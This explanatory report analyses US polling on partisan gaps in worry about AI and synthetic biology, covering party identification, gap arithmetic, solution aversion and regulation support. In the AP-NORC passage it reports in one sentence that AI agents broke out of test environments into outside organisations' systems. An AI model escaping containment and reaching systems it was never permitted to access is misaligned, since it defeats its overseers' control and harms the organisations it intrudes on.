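# Party Politics and Worry about Advanced AI and Synthetic Biology

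## What would it mean for worry about a technology to be partisan?

Some scientists and public bodies think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology could cause harm on a very large scale. In the United States, opinion about several other dangers, especially climate change, follows party lines. Whether opinion about AI and synthetic biology is also partisan depends a good deal on what "partisan" means.

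Fear about AI takes two main forms. One is misuse, where somebody uses a very capable system to attack computer networks or build a weapon, for example. The other is loss of control, where the system acts in ways that its developers did not intend and cannot stop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI, lists biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. A third heading covers broad social effects such as disruption of the labour market, which worry many voters but are distinct from catastrophe.

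Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new biological parts or organisms, or the redesign of existing ones. It has ordinary uses in treating disease, raising crop yields and cleaning up pollution, as the National Academies' news release *If Misused, Synthetic Biology Could Expand the Possibility of Creating New Weapons* (2018) explains. People worry that a dangerous engineered organism could escape from a laboratory by accident, or that someone could release one on purpose. In the accompanying report, the National Academies advised the US Department of Defense to keep its existing biological defences and also to prepare for what the new methods make possible.

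The two dangers overlap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that AI lowers the expertise needed to misuse biology as it improves at tasks such as pathogen design. A person who worries that a terrorist will design a virus with an AI system could reasonably tell a pollster that they fear either technology.

### Three senses of "partisan"

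People who call a worry partisan may mean that the two parties' supporters differ in how worried they are. In one of the surveys behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

Or they may mean that the supporters want different policies. Fox News (2026) polled voters on AI regulation in May. The two sides broadly agreed on the general aim, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans saying the priority was to protect the public interest. But they disagreed on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act independently.

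Or they may mean that the arguments for worry persuade only people who already hold one side's beliefs. If somebody argues that AI will end in disaster because private companies always put profit ahead of safety, a listener with a kinder view of business has no reason to accept the conclusion. By contrast, *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an undated essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. Her argument rests on telescope observations and orbital mechanics, which a socialist and a libertarian can check equally well.

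An opinion poll measures only who believes an argument, so it cannot show whether the argument has partisan premises. Americans divide by party over the physics of greenhouse gases, even though that physics contains no premise about taxes or the size of government.

The difference between worry and policy reflects a difference between two kinds of claim. A hazard claim is that a danger is real and of a certain size, for example that an engineered virus could escape and kill millions. A remedy claim is that a given policy would reduce a danger at an acceptable cost, for example that requiring DNA manufacturers to vet their customers would cut this risk and be worth the expense. Somebody can accept the hazard claim and reject the remedy claim, perhaps because they expect the trade to move to a country without the rule.

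People who have never thought about catastrophe may also want rules on AI, and concern about privacy is reason enough. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years. Whether someone supports or opposes regulation is therefore a poor measure of how much they worry about catastrophe.

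### Reading a party gap

The party gap is the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who give it, in percentage points. It is positive when the answer is more common among Democrats and negative when it is more common among Republicans.

Between June 16 and July 19, 2026, Annenberg asked 1,320 American adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 80% said too little, as did 58% of Republicans. That 22-point gap is large, but a clear majority of each party gave the same answer. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that the parties disagree about AI regulation or that they agree.

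A reader cannot tell from the gap alone which story is better, and needs to see both percentages. Two invented examples show why. At 61% and 39%, the gap is again 22 points, but majorities of the two parties are on opposite sides. At 31% and 9%, the gap is still 22 points, but most people in both parties reject the statement.

With a gap of this size, a person's answer is also a weak guide to their party. Suppose a room has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and someone guesses "Democrat" for everybody who says "too little" and "Republican" for everybody else. They will be right about 80% of the Democrats and 42% of the Republicans, which is 61% of the room, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. In general, the share of right guesses is 50% plus half the gap.

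The size of the partisan gap also depends on which answer is compared. In the same survey, 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said there was "too much" regulation of AI, a gap of minus 1 point. Most of the 22-point gap came from people who thought the amount was about right, 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats. These figures show that Republicans are less likely to want more regulation, not that they want less.

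A gap close to nil does not mean that everyone agrees, either. In the June 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. That is a gap of 1 point, with each party split down the middle. The disagreement is there, but it runs through both parties instead of between them. (The question was about daily life, and a person can be uneasy about AI at work or in schools without expecting a catastrophe.)

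Answers to questions about remedies can also depend on who would carry out the remedy. In a separate survey in March 2025, Pew asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans did, a gap of minus 18 points. For the European Union, the figures were 54% and 33%, a gap of plus 21. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say in 2026 that their government had done too little about AI, but they had been less likely the year before to trust it to regulate AI effectively. This is less surprising given that a Republican was president.

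### Who counts as a Republican or a Democrat

Pollsters ask people their party, usually in two steps. People first say whether they are Democrats, Republicans or independents. Those who name a party then say how strongly they identify with it, and the others say whether they feel closer to one party. The polling company YouGov uses this method to sort people into seven categories, from strong Democrats to strong Republicans, and says pollsters and academics have used it for about 70 years.

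Leaners are people who call themselves independent but say they lean towards a party. In the 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*, 29% of adults called themselves Democrats and 28% Republicans, while another 19% leaned Democratic and 15% leaned Republican. So leaners make up about two-fifths of the wider Democratic group and a little over a third of the Republican one.

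Most independents who lean toward a party look like partisans who dislike the label. According to Pew Research Center, these leaners support their party's candidates almost as solidly as people who name the party when first asked, and hold similar views on issues, though they are on average younger and less engaged in politics. YouGov found that in Donald Trump's second term, 72% of Republican leaners approved of him strongly or somewhat, close to the figure for "not very strong" Republicans, while most independents with no lean disapproved. Pew therefore counts leaners with the party they lean toward. Annenberg seems to do the same, since it counts only 157 of its 1,320 respondents as independents, including people who did not answer the party question.

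A poll that leaves out leaners covers an older and more political group of people, and may show a different gap for that reason alone. The membership of each party's group also changes over time. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026), which counts leaners with the parties, shows a four-point Republican lead at the end of 2024 becoming an eight-point Democratic lead a year later. If worried leaners stop leaning Republican, the remaining Republicans will look less worried even though nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

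Party is also different from ideology, which pollsters measure by asking people to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. The two overlap only partly, and more among Republicans than Democrats. Gallup found in 2025 that 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative, while 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal, up from 25% in 1994. It matters which of the two a theory is about. If conservatives are wary of new things by temperament, the effect should also show up among conservative Democrats. If people take their fears from party leaders, a moderate Republican should follow Republican leaders more than Democratic ones.

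### The simple prediction

Republicans distrust regulation and doubt climate science more than Democrats do. Warnings about AI and engineered organisms often come from scientists and often end in a call for regulation. Many people would therefore predict, without looking at any data on AI or biology, that Republicans dismiss these risks more than Democrats do.

Its starting points are solid enough. In September 2024, Gallup found that 69% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats thought the government regulated business and industry too much. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of Government’s Role*, 65% of Republicans said that such regulation usually does more harm than good, and 82% of Democrats called it necessary to protect the public interest. On climate, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that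 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans think the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity.

"Distrust" can mean regulatory scepticism or dislike of the present government. Regulatory scepticism is a general expectation that government rules fail, cost too much or threaten freedom, and a person can have it or lack it whoever is president. Dislike of the present government is much less stable. In Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power* (2025), the share of Democrats who thought the federal government too powerful had risen from 25% to 66% in a year, while the Republican share had fallen from 75% to 58%. Over the same change of president, views changed little on whether government was doing too many things better left to individuals and businesses, with 74% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats saying it was. The prediction depends on regulatory scepticism,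 the steadier attitude. That scepticism also has to carry over from business in general to AI, and Gallup points out that people who hear "regulation of business" may think of anything from banking oversight to paperwork for small firms.

The argument is weak where it moves from these attitudes to dismissing a danger. The attitudes could lead to dismissal in two ways. A person who dislikes the usual remedy may come to doubt the danger, since admitting it would strengthen the case for the remedy. Or a person who has decided that climate scientists exaggerate may expect other scientists with alarming forecasts to exaggerate too.

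*AI safety can't afford a second cause* applies the first story to climate change. In its account, the proposed solutions (regulation, international coordination, constraints on industry) suited the left's existing preferences, affected industries worked to present the issue as left-wing, and activists made things worse by taking up unrelated causes. The essay warns that AI could become partisan in the same way, although it concedes that "beat China" sounds as right-wing as "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing. It is an advocate's argument by analogy and offers no data on attitudes toward AI.

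Some of the essay's readers did not accept the analogy. One replied that treating regulation as a left-wing idea is too broad to be useful, citing Reform UK, a right-wing British party whose prospective voters, he said, divide almost evenly over climate action. He expected AI safety to split nationalists from internationalists instead, which would fit the Fox News result on coordination with other countries. Another reader thought that much of the left regards AI as a scam. If he is right, the prediction could fail among Democrats, because people who think a technology does not work have little reason to fear its power.

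Evidence on policy alone cannot confirm the prediction. People who distrust rules in general will tend to distrust rules about AI, however large they think the danger is, so a gap on remedy questions is to be expected even if the prediction is false. The prediction requires a positive party gap on hazard questions for both AI and synthetic biology. It also implies that, within each party, the people who most distrust regulation or most doubt climate science should be the least worried. The party averages could differ without this pattern, for instance if Republican leaders had played down the danger and their supporters had believed them.

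## Which party's supporters worry more about AI?

In polls from 2026, Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In 2025 there was almost no gap, and in polls from before 2024 Republicans were usually the warier party. This shift is hard to explain by Republican doubts about regulation and climate science, which are much older than 2025. If those doubts made people dismiss AI risk, the effect should have appeared in the earlier polls too.

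### Republicans were warier at first

The earliest detailed figures come from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, when Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. Like Pew, they counted people who leaned toward a party as its supporters (Zhang and Dafoe 2019, *Appendix A*). Each person read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. They then said how far they supported or opposed developing AI further (Center for the Governance of AI, *General attitudes toward AI*).

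Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) listed Republicans and people aged 73 or older among the groups less supportive of advancing AI. It suggested that the unsupportive groups were those least likely to design AI and most likely to suffer from it. If so, party might only be a proxy for education, income or experience with computers.

In the regression tables in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, which compare people of the same age, sex, race, education, employment, income, religion and computing background, Democrats still scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than Republicans in support for AI, with a standard error of 0.06. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 58% of Democrats would be more supportive than the average Republican of the same background, compared with 50% if party had no effect. The difference is modest, about as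 large as the one between men and women (0.17) and smaller than the effect of programming experience (0.30).

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do nearly all economically useful work better than a typical person. On this question, the difference between the parties shrank to 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So Republicans in 2018 were less supportive than Democrats of AI in general, but the survey doesn't clearly show the same for the very capable kind described in warnings of catastrophe. People may also oppose a technology because they see no use for it, rather than because they fear it.

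Pew measures worry more directly by regularly asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 37% of the whole country. Since the parties were roughly equal in size, the Republican share must have been in the low or middle forties. By 2023, the Democratic share had risen to 46%. The Republican share had risen to 59%, according to Mahoning Matters, a local news site in Ohio, which left a gap of 13 points, about the same as in 2021.

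### The gap closes and then reverses

In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Democratic concern had risen 20 points in four years, but 15 of those points came before the 2023 survey, while Republican concern was also rising. Between 2023 and 2025 the gap between the parties shifted by 14 points, 9 of them because Republicans became less concerned. Probably few of these Republicans switched to being more excited than concerned, since only about one in ten people in either party felt that way in 2025, and the national share was no lower in 2023.

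Other evidence from 2025 also suggests that the parties were close. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), based on a survey of 2,519 people in October 2025, concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. This was not due to a lack of worry, as nearly 70% of Americans in that survey expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes.

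By the end of the year, Democrats were becoming more worried than Republicans. In December, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry had risen by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents. It must have risen by less than 7 points among Republicans, since the overall rise was only 7.

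Views of AI companies changed in the same direction. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Two years earlier, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 65% and 53%, so Democrats had gone from 1 point less likely than Republicans to lack confidence to 12 points more likely. Distrust of the government as a regulator of AI shifted even further, but a new president had taken office in those two years, while the companies had not changed hands.

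Pew asked its concern question again in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a national figure of 52%, up two points from the year before, and breaks it down by age but not by party. Data on the party gap in 2026 come from other pollsters, who asked different questions, several of them about the speed of AI development.

When YouGov (2026) polled Americans for the *Economist* in May, 71% thought AI was developing too fast. Most supporters of both parties and most independents held this view, but it was more common among Democrats (77%) than among independents (69%) or Republicans (68%).

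The gap was wider in September, at 22 points. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran a poll from September 24 to 28, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives the national result as 64% "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". The Democratic figure is almost the same as in May, and the Republican one is 14 points lower. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, or the drop may reflect differences between the two polling organisations' methods.

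Age does not explain the September gap. Young people lean Democratic and are more likely than older people to say AI is developing too fast (70% of those under 30, compared with 60% of those 60 or older). But even if every Democrat were under 30 and every Republican were 60 or older, age alone would produce a gap of about 10 points, less than half of what the poll found.

"Too fast" is also ambiguous, because it can express fear of the technology but also involves a judgement about what the country would lose by slowing down. In the same AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. On other priorities, Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China,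 while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm. A Republican who fears losing control of AI, but fears losing to China more, could reasonably say that the pace is about right.

People can also be uneasy about AI for reasons other than its speed. One Republican in New Mexico told the Associated Press that AI would be overused, would weaken personal connections and could make people lazy, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

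YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a gap of similar size that month on a question about danger itself. From September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said that the risks of AI were very serious. This 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is better evidence for the simple prediction than the AP-NORC result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of China or of slowing down. But the percentages leave out people who think the risks are somewhat serious, along with those who think there are none, so the gap shows a difference in strong worry and may overstate the difference in worry of any kind.

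*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June report by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution in developing AI, has a chapter headed "Partisan differences are negligible." Most of the policy questions in its survey of Americans set an option against the strongest objection to it. That is a fair way to test support for a policy, but it doesn't measure well how frightened people are. The survey was also fairly small, with a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample and about twice that for a difference between two halves of it, so it could easily have missed a gap like the 9 points YouGov found in May.

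Mistrust of AI has been growing among supporters of both parties, and on at least some questions it grew faster among Republicans. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. Republicans were still the political group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who did fell from 41% to 35%, the largest drop of any group.

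So far, neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to do a better job on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

### Do the parties differ over catastrophe?

None of the questions so far mentions the end of humanity, but a few pollsters have asked about catastrophe directly.

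In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of those who had voted for Joe Biden. That July, the AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, in which 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which first reported the results, adds that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event.

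Two years later the order had changed. In a 2025 poll by the University of Massachusetts and YouGov, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that AI would threaten humanity, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

The gaps in these three polls are minus 10, minus 3 and plus 7. They are weak evidence of a trend, because the wording differs each time and the first poll compares voters for two candidates instead of supporters of two parties. But Pew's much larger surveys show the same reversal over about the same period. The partisan gap in fear of catastrophe seems to have moved with the gap in general unease about AI.

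In all three polls, most people on each side accepted that AI could or would threaten humanity, which suggests that Republicans don't reject the idea out of hand. But it is easy to say yes to such a question, and a person who says AI "could" threaten humanity may put the chance at one in two or one in a million. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey is a little more informative because it asked people how likely they thought various global risks were and how bad the impact would be. "Harmful consequences of AI" came joint last of 15 risks for likelihood, at 45%, and second from last for impact. People would probably answer differently now, since the survey predates ChatGPT by years, but the results show that people can accept a danger when a pollster names it and still rank it below most others.

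More recent polling suggests that the parties disagree about what to give up for safety at least as much as about the danger. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but it gives no party split for that figure. Respondents were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. These voters may accept the hazard claim but reject the remedy claim because they think the remedy would mean giving up too much.

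A similar pattern appeared among local politicians and officials before the public's party gap reversed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of the risks and benefits they were asked about, but Democrats consistently favoured regulation more. Officials follow politics far more closely than most voters do, so one might expect them to have picked up any party line on the dangers of AI that existed at the time.

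### Which harms divide the parties?

Jobs, privacy and the environment come up in polls more often than extinction. The table compares harms that have figures for both parties' supporters.

| Harm | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | 35% | 21% | +14 |
| AI will harm privacy and data security | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | 74% | 65% | +9 |
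| AI will threaten humanity | Cobb County Courier, 2025 | 60% | 53% | +7 |

Democrats worry more on all three measures, and the gap is smallest for extinction. That ranking isn't very reliable, because the extinction figures are from 2025, when the parties were close on everything, and the other two are from 2026, when their views had begun to diverge.

Comparing harms within the same survey is cleaner. In 2025, the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) asked whether AI would do more to hurt or to help various things. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good to the environment. The figures were 38% and 32% for the economy, and 30% and 23% for the respondents themselves. The gap between the parties varied little, at 9, 6 and 7 points.

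EPIC also asked how concerned people were about the environmental impact of several industries. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every one, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points, even though the parties are far apart on climate change. EPIC points out that data centres in rural areas have raised energy demand and utility costs, which people can complain about without having any view on global warming.

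Democrats are noticeably more likely than Republicans to worry about their own jobs. But in the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, and in the Fox News poll of December 2025, more than four in ten Democrats and more than four in ten Republicans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. The parties were also nearly equal on questions about loneliness and productivity in the University of Massachusetts poll. So Republicans seem about as likely as Democrats to believe that AI will hurt society in these ways, even where fewer of them expect to be hurt personally.

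### Extinction persuades least

Many people in both parties tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether this belief leads people to act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which messages about AI would make them most likely to take steps such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

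The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which here means AI causing human extinction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message a little over three times. This method is called maximum difference scaling. People can't rate every message highly, as they could if asked for marks out of ten, because they have to pick a least compelling message each time.

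Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that the subject appealed to people rather than the wording. Trippenbach and colleagues describe children's safety as a bipartisan concern, though they give no scores by party to support this. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive of the four, and existential risk came last overall.

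The paper offers three explanations from psychology: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the experiment tested none of them. It ranked messages without varying how much they mentioned death or how closely they related to the reader's experience.

The ranking also has limits as a measure of worry. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one bad message can pull down the average. This happened with mental health, where an odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score, while the other two scored about zero, meaning that people picked them as best and worst almost equally often. The scores are relative, so someone deeply afraid of extinction but even more afraid for their job would mark down an extinction message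 whenever it appeared alongside one about jobs. The paper also comes from people at organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they measured usefulness for a campaign, which isn't the same as how much people worry.

Messages about extinction did badly with nearly everybody. Extinction was the worst or second-worst of six themes for most groups in the survey, and its highest rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which the researchers attribute to a worldview concerned with security.

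Because the scores are relative, they indicate that Trump voters rank such weapons higher among the dangers of AI than Democrats do, but do not necessarily fear them more. A weapon of mass destruction built with the help of AI is still a catastrophic risk, so pollsters who ask only about machines destroying humanity could easily miss a kind of worry that Republicans rank higher.

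## Does distrust of regulation make people dismiss AI risk?

Someone who distrusts regulation can accept a warning about AI and still oppose a licensing law because she expects the agency to be slow or to favour the biggest companies. Or her dislike of the law might lead her to doubt the warning itself. Doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy usually proposed for it is called solution aversion.

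Of these two reactions, only solution aversion would produce a party gap in worry. There is good evidence that Republicans support AI rules less than Democrats do, but little evidence that this makes them less worried about AI. Most Republicans still want more AI regulation, so they don't have the dislike of the remedy that solution aversion requires.

### The experiments on solution aversion

The term comes from Campbell and Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014). They ran four studies, three about environmental science and one about crime, to find out why Republicans are more sceptical than Democrats about climate change. They suggested that Republicans were reacting to the remedies at least as much as to the problem.

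Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the climate experiment. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. One version emphasised a carbon tax or another form of government regulation. The other emphasised the free market, with innovative green technology as an example. The researchers also asked people whether they believed temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees.

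Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation as the remedy believed the forecast, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The forecast was the same, so the proposed remedy seems to have changed Republicans' view of a physical fact. Democrats believed the forecast equally often whichever remedy they read about.

In the crime experiment, people read about violent home break-ins and a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. When the proposal was to loosen them, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. So if solution aversion is real, it isn't limited to conservatives.

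The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If the climate experiment had 188, split evenly by party and by remedy, each of the two Republican percentages would come from 47 people, and the 33-point difference between them would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. Small experiments also tend to overestimate effects, because with so few people only a large difference is statistically significant, and significant results are easier to publish. Duke Today reports that the researchers said larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

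It is also unclear why the remedy mattered. Campbell and Kay think people deny a problem when its solution threatens their ideology. But the percentages would look the same if Republicans who read a forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax guessed that an environmental campaigner wrote both, and trusted the forecast less for that reason.

Evidence from a larger sample is consistent with solution aversion but doesn't test it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked over 1,000 Americans about their belief in climate change and their support for one of two policies, a cap-and-trade scheme or a carbon tax whose revenue would be returned. People who believed more strongly in climate change were more likely to support the policy, especially among Republicans. Belief accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in support among Republicans and 15% among Democrats. Sceptical Republicans may see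 no point in paying to solve a problem they doubt, or Republicans may come to doubt the problem because they dislike the policies. Van Boven and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, and they name solution aversion as a possibility.

Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on AI, though it would not be hard to run. All participants would read the same expert estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Half would then read about a federal agency with the power to halt training, and half about a remedy relying on private insurers and the courts. If Republicans in the first group believed the estimate less, that would be solution aversion about AI, or at least the same pattern that Campbell and Kay found for climate. A third version could propose a remedy many Democrats would dislike, such as handing the most powerful systems to the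 military.

Distrust of regulation may affect views of AI risk less than it affected views of climate change, because many people have no settled idea of how AI risk would be addressed. Republicans in 2014, by contrast, had heard about carbon taxes for years and knew what their party thought of them. Voters may have only recently begun to link warnings about AI with regulation, so the effect could have started late. This possibility weakens the objection that Republicans were the warier party in earlier polls.

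### Most Republicans want more regulation of AI

Solution aversion requires people to dislike the solution, which here is regulation. In 2024, 69% of Republicans told Gallup that the government regulated business too much. But only 7% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the spring of 2026 that the government had regulated AI too much, and 9% did in the summer. The change of president between the Gallup and Annenberg surveys may explain part of the difference, but the difference is too large for that to be the only cause. This suggests that Republicans' scepticism about regulating business in general carries over only weakly to AI.

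Republicans also moved towards regulation during 2026. The share who said there was too little regulation rose from 53% in the spring to 58% in the summer, while the share who said the amount was about right fell from 38% to 31%. The change is within the margin of error for a group of about 500 people, but other polls later in the year gave similar results. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported regulation.

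The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported almost the same split from a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia that month. The poll offered a choice between more government regulation and companies regulating themselves, but not everyone sees these as alternatives. One Republican who uses ChatGPT told the newspaper that both the government and the companies had to be accountable.

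Partisan gaps of over 20 points nearly disappear when pollsters ask about particular rules. In February 2026, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults about proposals taken mostly from bills in Congress. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that at least 73% of Republicans supported each proposal, including a new federal agency to enforce AI regulation.

| Proposal or opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
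|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (spring) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (summer) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves (Georgia) | Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 82% | 61% | +21 |
| Create a federal agency for AI | Program for Public Consultation | 85% | 79% | +6 |
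| Test new AI programs that make critical decisions | Program for Public Consultation | 82% | 78% | +4 |
| Audit such programs already in use | Program for Public Consultation | 77% | 73% | +4 |
| Make a treaty to regulate large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation | 82% | 78% | +4 |
| Label deepfakes | Program for Public Consultation | 88% | 89% | −1 |

The small gaps between the parties come from an unrepresentative set of proposals. The Program chose its topics because earlier surveys had found majorities of both parties in favour, so proposals that split the parties were less likely to be included. It also informs people about proposals before asking for their view, and recruits them from online panels that anyone can join. It is also easy to favour a treaty when the question includes no alternative, such as the independent course that most Republicans preferred in the Fox News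 poll.

Even so, if scepticism of regulation were strong, it should have shown up here. People who distrust bureaucracy have most reason to oppose the proposed federal agency. That proposal has the largest partisan gap on the Program's list, but the gap is 6 points, and nearly four in five Republicans supported the agency.

### Expected harm explains little of the gap in support

In the summer Annenberg survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. This 5-point gap is small enough to be due to chance in a survey of this size, whereas the gap on regulation was 22 points.

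A small difference in expectations might still cause a large difference in support for rules. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of people in the spring survey who expected a very negative impact said the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected a very positive one, a difference of 40 points.

The parties' expectations were much closer together than that. About 8 in 100 Republicans would have had to change their answer about AI's impact for the party to match the Democrats. Even if all of them had moved from the most optimistic group to the most pessimistic, Republican support for more regulation would have risen by only about 3 points (8% of 40). The gap in support between the parties that spring was 24 points, so something other than expected harm must explain most of it.

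But "impact on the country" is a crude measure of worry. When Annenberg asked about specific harms in the summer, the gaps between the parties were larger: 21 points on the environment, 16 on jobs and 9 on children's safety online. By September, the parties were 24 points apart on whether the risks of AI were very serious, about as far apart as they were on regulation. A better measure of worry would probably explain more of the gap in support for regulation. None of these questions shows whether disliking regulation made some Republicans less worried.

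Views on data centres also fit poorly with the idea that Republicans object to government limits on the industry as such. The share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39% in the spring to 54% in the summer. Opponents in Georgia told pollsters they were concerned about the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use. These are ordinary local objections, but acting on them usually means asking a public authority to refuse permission.

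### Trust in the regulator depends on who governs

People who say in 2026 that "the government" has done too little about AI are partly judging Donald Trump's administration. Apart from their views on AI, Democrats have a reason to judge it harshly and Republicans have a reason to judge it leniently.

In 2024, with Joe Biden in office, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Democrats went from 16 points below Republicans to 13 points above them, a swing of 29 points in two years. Scepticism about regulation itself is unlikely to have changed so quickly in both parties and in opposite directions.

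But six in ten Republicans still lacked confidence in a government led by their own party. Some of this may be the steadier scepticism that the simple prediction relies on, and some may be doubt that officials understand the technology.

Democrats' answers show why lack of confidence in the regulator is a poor measure of distrust of regulation. In Pew's survey, 74% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, which began on the same day, 77% said the government had done too little. If both samples represent Democrats well, at least half of all Democrats held both opinions at once. These opinions are compatible, since a person can think that the present government regulates AI badly because it barely tries, and want it to try harder.

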